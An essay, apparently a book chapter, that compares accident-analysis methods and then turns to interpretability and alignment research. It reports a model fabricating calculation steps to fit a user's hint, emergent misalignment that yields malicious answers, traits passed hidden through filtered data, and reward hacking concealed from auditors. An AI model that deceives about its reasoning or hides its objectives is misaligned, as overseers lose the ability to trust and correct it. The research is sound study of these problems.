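An explanation of an accident shouldn't depend on who does the analysis. Branford's thesis examined whether AcciMap meets this standard, because people were using it to choose safety measures and assumed, without checking, that its results were correct and repeatable.

According to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), early studies such as those by Salmon and colleagues (2012) and Underwood and Waterson (2014) mostly compared methods on criteria such as the time and expertise they required. One criticism of STAMP was that its list of control failures came from engineering and fitted social systems awkwardly. Underwood and Waterson applied three methods to a train accident and found that a model based on the older Swiss cheese approach could also support a systems analysis. In that approach, an accident happens when holes in successive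 layers of defense line up. Their finding weakens the claim that analysts need the newer methods to look beyond an operator's mistake.

The 2023 paper also describes a comparison of four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two using each method. The causes identified overlapped by 65 percent between the two STAMP analyses and 38 percent between the two AcciMap analyses. Between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis, the overlap was as low as 8 percent. In another study, three teams drew AcciMaps of the same healthcare case and found 15, 21 and 31 causal links. They agreed more about the immediate events than about the organizational causes, which AcciMap is supposed to add.

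In the 2023 test, 30 safety practitioners analyzed a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber automated test vehicle hit a pedestrian. They received training in each method, did the analysis, and repeated it four weeks later. The researchers gave them a list of contributing factors, so participants only had to organize the factors. With AcciMap, they placed each factor at a level and then drew links between factors. With CAST, they assigned each factor to a control or feedback channel and then classified what had gone wrong.

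| | AcciMap: placing factors | AcciMap: drawing links | CAST: assigning factors | CAST: classifying failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, four weeks apart | 76% | 36% | 66% | 43% |
| Two different people | 57% | 27% | 61% | 56% |

The percentages show how much of one analysis also appeared in the other. Two people using AcciMap typically agreed on only about a quarter of the links, which turn a list of circumstances into an explanation. On a measure that combines all the results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, agreement between analysts was 0.31 with AcciMap and 0.49 with CAST.

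CAST had some advantages in this test. Its users received a finished control structure and only 17 factors, compared with 37 for AcciMap, and classifying a failure is a different task from drawing a link. The researchers also measured agreement between people only among ten experienced practitioners, using their second attempts. That may be why they agreed with one another on CAST's classifications more often than participants in the full group agreed with their own earlier answers.

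Analysts in a real investigation might agree more, because they would have days instead of an hour and could discuss the evidence. But they would also have to find the factors themselves, which could make them agree less.

Analysts can agree with each other and still be wrong. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared practitioners' results with an expert analysis and judged the accuracy of both AcciMap and STAMP unsatisfactory. The expert analysis also relied on judgment, so a practitioner who differed from it was not necessarily wrong.

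Combining several people's maps may capture causes that one person missed, but it can also combine their mistakes. Standard categories are another possible remedy. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) describes a scheme for accidents in organized outdoor activities, with 107 specific types of factor. Such a scheme can help people use the same label for the same factor, but it doesn't show whether one factor caused another.

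The choice of method depends partly on what the user values. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) compared methods on the same Uber crash, using theoretical and practical criteria, and recommended AcciMap. The 2023 study favored CAST because analysts using it agreed more often. The crash also shows how investigators can apply these methods to an AI system and the company operating it.

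### Hindsight

Both procedures start from an accident and work backwards. An analyst who follows HPOG's instruction to ask how each cause came about will reach the 1979 approval of Well 5, but not the thousands of similar approvals that did no harm. Hindsight bias can then make the Well 5 approval look more reckless than it was.

STAMP offers a partial answer, because the analyst must record what each controller believed and what circumstances it faced. The local health unit, for instance, had reason to doubt that the water was to blame, because people associated *E. coli* mainly with meat and some patients lived outside the area the utility supplied. These facts make the unit's delay easier to understand, but the analyst still chooses which beliefs to record, knowing that the water was contaminated.

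Using the method before an accident would be a better protection. Leveson and colleagues suggest analyzing a working system to find where its controls are weakening. An analyst could write down the expected failures and later count how many happened.

### Finding what one looks for

HPOG requires each causal chain in an AcciMap to reach the organizational level, so every finished AcciMap will contain organizational causes. Their presence therefore can't count as evidence that the organization mattered. STAMP has a similar problem, because it defines an accident as the result of inadequate control and then directs the analyst to find the inadequate controls.

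Vicente and Christoffersen reported that the causes of the Walkerton outbreak closely matched Rasmussen's framework. This match is weaker evidence for the framework than it seems, because a framework in which every level contributes to an accident will fit the findings of almost any thorough public inquiry.

Supporters can answer that investigators who stop at the operator's mistake are biased too. They can also point to specific claims in these analyses that could have proved false. For example, the inquiry could check whether the new laboratory knew about the reporting guidelines.

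Rasmussen's broader claim is that if some safety measure had prevented the immediate cause of an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later. This is harder to test because, for a single accident, nobody can observe what would have happened instead. The claim also resembles the excuse Thompson rejected, that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway.

Comparing places that had accidents with places that didn't would be more informative. The provincial cuts and new laboratory arrangements affected towns all over Ontario, so they can't explain by themselves why the outbreak happened in Walkerton. The shallow well, the nearby farm and the missing chlorine checks explain that much better. The provincial decisions help explain why nobody outside the utility caught the problem in time.

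### Individual blame

Leveson and colleagues wrote that whenever one of them presented the Walkerton analysis, one or two people in the audience objected that the Koebel brothers were simply the cause. Most of them worked for regulators or accident investigation agencies. The researchers replied that an investigator looking for someone to blame can stop at the operators, but preventing the next accident requires knowing why the operators were unqualified, why nobody checked them and why warnings didn't reach the people who could act.

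The reply is convincing about prevention, because the inquiry recommended binding rules, mandatory training and enough money for the ministry, and none of these would follow from the finding that two brothers had lied. But police arrested the brothers in May 2003, before the province had carried out most of those recommendations.

It is less convincing as a reason to stop asking who was responsible. HPOG's rule against naming individuals at the upper levels protects people from blame for honest errors, but it also protects the most powerful. The environment minister was an identifiable person who had received a written request and chose not to change the law. On an AcciMap, that choice could become "inadequate legislation." Leveson and colleagues repeatedly name the Koebels but identify the minister only by office.

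An analyst can avoid this by recording separately, for each cause on the map, who acted, what they knew and what else they could have done. The analyst could then apply Thompson's tests to a minister as well as to a foreman.

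## How researchers trace a computation inside a neural network

An analyst drawing an AcciMap has to judge from letters, logs and testimony whether one event led to another. Researchers who study neural networks draw similar diagrams, with arrows from one part of a computation to the next, but they can test whether an arrow is correct by changing the network and running the same input again.

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, published a method for drawing such diagrams and used it on one of its models. In one example, the model correctly added 36 and 59, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation didn't match the computation they had traced.

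### Why single neurons explain so little

Researchers often call a network's units neurons. They can't explain a network just by finding out what activates each neuron and writing down its job, because a typical neuron takes part in many unrelated functions. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), this is probably due in part to superposition: a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them.

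An invented network with four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Law | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poetry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Medicine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later unit can check for a concept by adding the activations of that concept's two neurons, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. A text about law then gives 1 for law and 0 for every other concept. But someone who watches neuron 2 alone learns only that the text is about basketball, law or poetry, and switching that neuron off stops the network from detecting any of the three.

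The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together. A text about both basketball and medicine activates all four neurons, and the same calculation then finds all six concepts. When such overlaps are rare, a network can represent many more concepts than it has neurons, because 100 neurons form 4,950 different pairs.

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections in the tiny worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain the worm's behavior.

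### From features to a tested graph

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. In a typical layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons works on each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues set out to replace the neurons with units a person could interpret.

They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the blocks of neurons put out. Its units are the features. Training kept down the sum of two penalties:

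total penalty = reconstruction error + λ × cost of the active features

The number λ sets how strongly training favors using few features at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features. On average, about 235 were active for each token, and the reconstruction error was about 22 percent. Researchers work out what a feature means and name it only after training, mainly by reading the passages of text that activate it most.

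Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the features for the neurons. On a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement produced the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts (a prompt is the text the model receives). The researchers therefore build a separate version for each prompt they study, copying the attention patterns from the original model and adding corrections where the features don't reproduce the original's calculations. These changes force the replacement to match the original exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that both work the same way.

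Researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. Each arrow has a number, which is the activation of its starting node multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the weight is 1.5, it contributes 3 to the next feature. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can see which earlier nodes mattered most. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important nodes and arrows, and researchers group the remaining features by hand.

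The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by intervening in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

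### How the model added 36 and 59

Nobody programmed Claude 3.5 Haiku to add. In the graph, Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths of two kinds, rather than memorized answers to every small sum or the method that schools teach, in which one adds the ones, carries and then adds the tens.

One kind of path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other kind deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Neither path determines the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

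The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs this intermediate step. Suppose a single unit adds one contribution from each number and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the four contributions together exceed twice the threshold. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit must be active for at least one of those sums, even though neither equals 5. For the same reason, a single unit can't detect whether two inputs differ.

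The interventions largely confirmed that the paths were separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Its estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model should have added 6 and 6 in the last place and answered 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

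Better evidence comes from text with no plus sign. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in academic citations. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because the journal's volumes are numbered from 1959 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### The model's explanation of its method

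When asked how it had added the numbers, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The researchers also traced how the model produced the answer 95 in that conversation. They found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and separately learned to add during training. Its explanation described a correct method, but not the one it had used. Human participants in the choice-blindness experiments also gave sincere reasons for choices they hadn't made.

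The graph is incomplete, so the researchers can't rule out that the model also does something like carrying in the part the graph misses. But in the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones column, whereas the model's estimate of the answer's size hardly changed when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path.

The model's written explanation was more misleading on a harder problem. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from this hint. Since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, it gave 0.8 as the cosine and presented this in its written steps as the result of a calculation. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps led to those instead. When asked for the square root of 64, which it could work out, the model answered 8 whatever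 the user suggested.

An outsider could have caught this mismatch without an attribution graph by changing the hint, which requires no access to the model's weights. The graph also showed the route by which the hint had its effect, but not why the model relied on it.

Models can sometimes report their own internal states correctly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about it. In some conditions, models noticed the insertion and named the concept. A model's account of itself can therefore depend on its internal state, but the account alone doesn't show when it does.

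### How much a graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases they published, they identified only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

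Ameisen and colleagues also scored individual graphs. A strict score counts only influence that runs through features all the way from the prompt to the output. One graph of the 18-layer model got 61 percent on this score, and 80 percent on a more lenient one, called completeness, which gives partial credit. Removing nodes to make a graph readable lowers the score, as an example with another prompt shows:

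| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

A high score means features account for most of the computation in the replacement model. To see whether the original model works the same way, the researchers compared the effects a graph predicted with the effects they measured. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later.

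The published interventions are a weaker test than they look. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once and reported the layer at which the change had the largest effect. This can confirm that a group matters, but it gives little evidence of how much. The intervention method also guaranteed that some effects would agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answers, and they named and grouped the features before measuring any effects.

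Researchers using this method can also discover that they were wrong, whereas every AcciMap will contain organizational causes because the procedure requires them. The Anthropic researchers set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't plan its rhymes, but found that it sometimes does. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it," the model had features active for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit," the next line ended in "habit." When they inserted "green," it ended in "green," but the same change at any other token had no effect. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

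### What the 2025 graphs left out

The largest gap was in explaining attention. The researchers copied the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph could show which information moved between tokens but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, it correctly chose B. But the graph showed little more than a feature for text that follows "(B)" and left out the important part, how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

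Unfamiliar input caused a different problem. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were corrections, which have no interpretable meaning.

The graphs also showed only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for being unable to answer a question that were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model named the sport of the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined to name one for an invented person, Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess. They found this mechanism by comparing prompts, because a graph of one answer would have left out the inactive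 features. Inquiries have a similar problem with omissions, such as the chlorine checks nobody made at Walkerton.

Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Even in arithmetic, they at first thought the feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5. They could check that feature against all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but nobody can check a feature for refusing requests that thoroughly.

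### The method in 2026

The estimate of one prompt in four describes the tools of early 2025 on a model that is now two years old. Anthropic released the software for models with public weights two months later (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers have since extended the method to attention, and in April 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the interactive graphs, announced circuit tracing that includes attention. Others have tried to reduce the hours of human work, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes that language models can label the graphs.

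Longer texts need a coarser graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes graphs whose units are whole conversation turns instead of single tokens. In one test, the researchers gave a model 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each written to depend on a particular paragraph. For every question, the share of influence traced to the right paragraph was higher than it was for a neutral question. The instructions were artificial and distinct, so real ones would be harder to separate.

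Another approach starts with what a model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words, which the researchers collectively call the J-space.

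According to Anthropic, the J-space carries the intermediate steps of some silent reasoning. Once the concept "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But most of what a model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. When the researchers blocked it, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

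If this division holds up, a model should describe its own method more reliably when its reasoning passes through the J-space than when it works outside it. That would help explain the model's false account of how it added 36 and 59, provided that it adds small numbers outside the J-space.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) reviewed the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They discussed it with a member of the team, which was still revising it, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary provides scrutiny by specialists outside the team, but it isn't an independent replication.

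### When more than one explanation fits

Two networks can give the same answers by different steps. The small network described earlier detects whether two inputs differ by adding them and correcting the result when both are 1. Another network could subtract each input from the other, replace negative results with zero and add what is left. Both are right for every input, so comparing their answers wouldn't show which network is which. Switching off a unit in each would help, because the two networks would then fail on different inputs.

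An explanation can give the same outputs as a model without following the same steps. This is a familiar problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes such explanations from those that also match the model's steps, layer by layer. The school method of addition gives the right answer for 36 + 59 but fails the stricter test because the model uses different steps.

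Tracing can produce competing explanations even for one model and one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb. When they used a transcoder that worked on one layer at a time, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. When they used the cross-layer transcoder, a single early step replaced the chain. The first graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another, but the second did not.

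The training penalty favors the shorter version. Each active feature adds at most a fixed amount to the penalty, however many layers it affects, so one feature that acts on many layers can add less than seven features that each act on one layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but if the original model uses the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

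Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently. They found that a model represents numbers partly by their position in repeating cycles, such as cycles of 10 and 100, and proposed that it adds them somewhat as a clock adds hours. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as a version of this account, with the cycle of 10 corresponding to the last-digit path. But some important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit the cycle account. The two accounts overlap enough that both may be partly right, and neither includes carrying.

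Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model nevertheless has a single underlying explanation, the actual computation it performs on what it has learned to represent. If so, when graphs conflict, at least one is incomplete or wrong. Their standard is hard to apply, though, because it compares the explanation's intermediate values with the model's on a chosen set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a replacement model could match those values perfectly on its training data and still work differently on other inputs. Interventions can rule out some rival explanations, but the coarse ones in the 2025 studies could leave several that fit the results.

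### Using the explanations

Lindsey and colleagues studied why a model recommends a particular question for a patient. They told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and it suggested asking about disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model, although the condition was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

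That is a useful explanation of a textbook case. In another case, involving a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, features for a possible heart attack contributed to the model's answer, but the researchers couldn't tell what had activated them. They cautioned that their tools weren't advanced enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

Finding a feature also doesn't guarantee that changing it will usefully change the model's behavior. A preliminary note from May in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing it will have a useful effect. In June, Anthropic's researchers still described sparse autoencoders, a common tool for learning features, as valuable. They develop these tools themselves, so a better test of their value would be whether the tools help other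 people solve practical problems that simpler methods can't.

Even a complete explanation of a model might not explain the product that contains it. He and colleagues use flocks of birds to illustrate why studying single neurons reveals little about a network's behavior. A bird may steer toward the average heading of its neighbors, and nobody could discover that rule by studying one bird alone. Studying a model alone has a similar limit, because a chatbot's answer can also depend on its company's instructions, retrieved documents and other programs. A graph could show that the fourth paragraph of the instructions produced a harmful answer, but an investigator would still have to ask the company who wrote that paragraph and why nobody removed it.

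## Harmful model behavior that no trainer intended

Companies often train an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, a process called fine-tuning. The examples may teach it to write code or answer questions about insurance. Fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects, sometimes in harmful ways that appear in none of the examples and that no developer chose.

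Harmful behavior that no trainer intended is the closest counterpart in a neural network to organizational harm that nobody ordered in writing. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose the training data and then looked for side effects.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. When a user asked one model for a wish, it replied that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. The researchers called this pattern emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against the intentions its developers tried to build into it.

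*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two control conditions, neither of which caused the malicious answers. One fine-tuned models on secure code. The other used the same insecure answers, but the requests said that the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the malicious answers, because models in the second control also learned to write it. The difference was that the users in that control had asked for flawed code.

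Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these answers and then asked the copies 44 of Betley's test questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on incorrect answers caused misalignment in every field, while training on correct ones caused it in none. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

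In all these experiments, a language model had followed instructions to write the bad answers, so the answers might have carried traces of those instructions into the new model. Wang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, in which a model instead writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still caused misalignment. The written reasoning of some of these models referred to taking on a "bad boy persona."

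### A feature that controls the behavior

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to divide GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions rose most after fine-tuning. They then strengthened each one in the original model by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

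The most powerful of the ten features was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of characters. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers, it can make them more likely by strengthening a character who would give them. That character also has opinions about money and power, so the change spreads to other subjects.

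On this account, a trait that no fine-tuning example states can still be described in other text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to persona features in open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. People had written these descriptions of malicious behavior for other purposes, and the fine-tuning data didn't contain them.

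Giordani instead favors the explanation that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the effects of the model's earlier training in good behavior. A version of the model without that training assigned a sample malicious answer about the same probability as the misaligned version did. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. Still, this model didn't show general misalignment before the fine-tuning, so some other part of its training as an assistant may have prevented it, and fine-tuning could have weakened that part's effect.

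### How reliable the effect is

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that their susceptibility varied widely. The two newest were the least susceptible, though newer models weren't consistently better.

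Repairs are also hard to judge. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the measured misalignment by training on about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery in its own models, but traced it largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), another group found that three methods used in practice partly hid the problem, leaving models that behaved well in general but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

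### What kind of opacity this is

Emergent misalignment loosely resembles a group decision that no member's view matches, because the fine-tuned model's behavior matches no single training example. Unlike group members, however, examples don't have reasons that a procedure could combine. The cause is also less scattered than one might expect in a model with billions of weights, because changing one feature can produce or suppress much of the behavior.

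Training also resembles a moving standard, because each small adjustment starts from the weights that the last one left. But NASA's engineers justified each step, while nobody reviews the individual steps of training. Developers can review tests run during training, but these may reveal a problem too late. When Wang and colleagues used training data that was only 5 percent bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment test still showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared in the test when bad answers made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code.

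The parallel with an organization is weakest in what an investigator has to find out. Betley and colleagues chose the insecure code themselves and could compare it with secure code, so they knew from the start which data had caused the change, but had to discover how. Coate had no such comparison for the hotels in Victoria.

### A preference passed through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

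1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

In a test of this kind on a model with 7 billion weights, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that the original model chose cats in 3.1 percent of its answers and the student chose them in 91.1 percent. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference, chose cats in 2.9 percent. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment through data that looked harmless.

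### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In a hypothetical network with two weights, for example, the answer to a number question is the sum of both weights, and the strength of the network's preference for cats is the first weight alone.

| | First weight (liking for cats) | Second weight | Answer to the number question |
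|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Teacher, changed to like cats | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Student, after learning to answer 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Unrelated model, before training | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Unrelated model, after learning to answer 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The student starts as a copy of the original and has to raise its answer from 2 to 3. Both weights contribute equally to the answer, so training changes them equally, and the liking for cats rises from 1 to 1.5. The unrelated model is trained on the same number 3 but has to lower its answer to reach it, so its liking for cats falls.

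Let Δ be a small change to the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how much each answer in the training data changes with each weight. If training reduces the squared error, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is Δ·JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The first step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about.

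As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, this guarantee covers a single step, and real students take many. Shared starting weights also turn out not to be strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models and counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control student:

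| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, original training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect usually almost disappears between unrelated models, although in one case the preference rose by 61.1 points.

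Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher but left the instruction in place, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, which helps explain why the effect is weak when the teacher and student are different models.

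The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. One student model, taught to prefer wolves, named them in 50.4 percent of answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it named them in 12.9 percent, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it in a small model trained that way, so researchers still disagree about when it occurs.

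### What a reader of the data could find

Someone checking the training data for mentions of cats would find only numbers. Part of the signal may be in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another. A careful reader might notice that some numbers appear more often than in an ordinary model's lists, but nothing in the lists would connect this with cats.

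Ordinary prose can carry a preference in the same way. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favorite animal paraphrased texts without changing their meaning. When that animal was the dolphin, student models trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often if the texts were about something else, and 18.1 points more often if the texts contradicted the preference.

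Checking where the data came from may work better than reading it, because a developer can test the teacher directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method for finding a trait without knowing what to look for. Researchers use one teacher to write several datasets, train a copy of the model on each, and compare how the weights change. The method succeeded on seven new tasks, but it relies on a shared starting model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which a bias passed between different families of models through concise answers. None of the defenses tested there could reliably detect the bias in the data.

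Subliminal learning resembles divided knowledge. People can't detect the trait in the numbers without the model that generated them, and they can't tell from the model's weights where its outputs will be used. In the experiments, one team had all of this information. In a company, one group might know that a model has an unwanted trait while another group trains a new model on the first model's filtered output, and each could have complete records of its own work. The files might look the same if somebody had chosen the first model in order to pass on its trait, but that would be a case of hidden purpose.

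### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. They trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers wouldn't want, which is called reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams with different levels of access searched for the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it.

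Nobody can repeat such a test with people who already know the answer, so later researchers have used AI agents as investigators. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent solved the same puzzle in 13 percent of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Tools for examining the model's features and searching its training data were key to success. Anthropic had used this puzzle to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other cases.

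Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behavior was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second model write many fragments of text for the investigated model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0 percent. Tools for examining the model's internals were less effective than this one.

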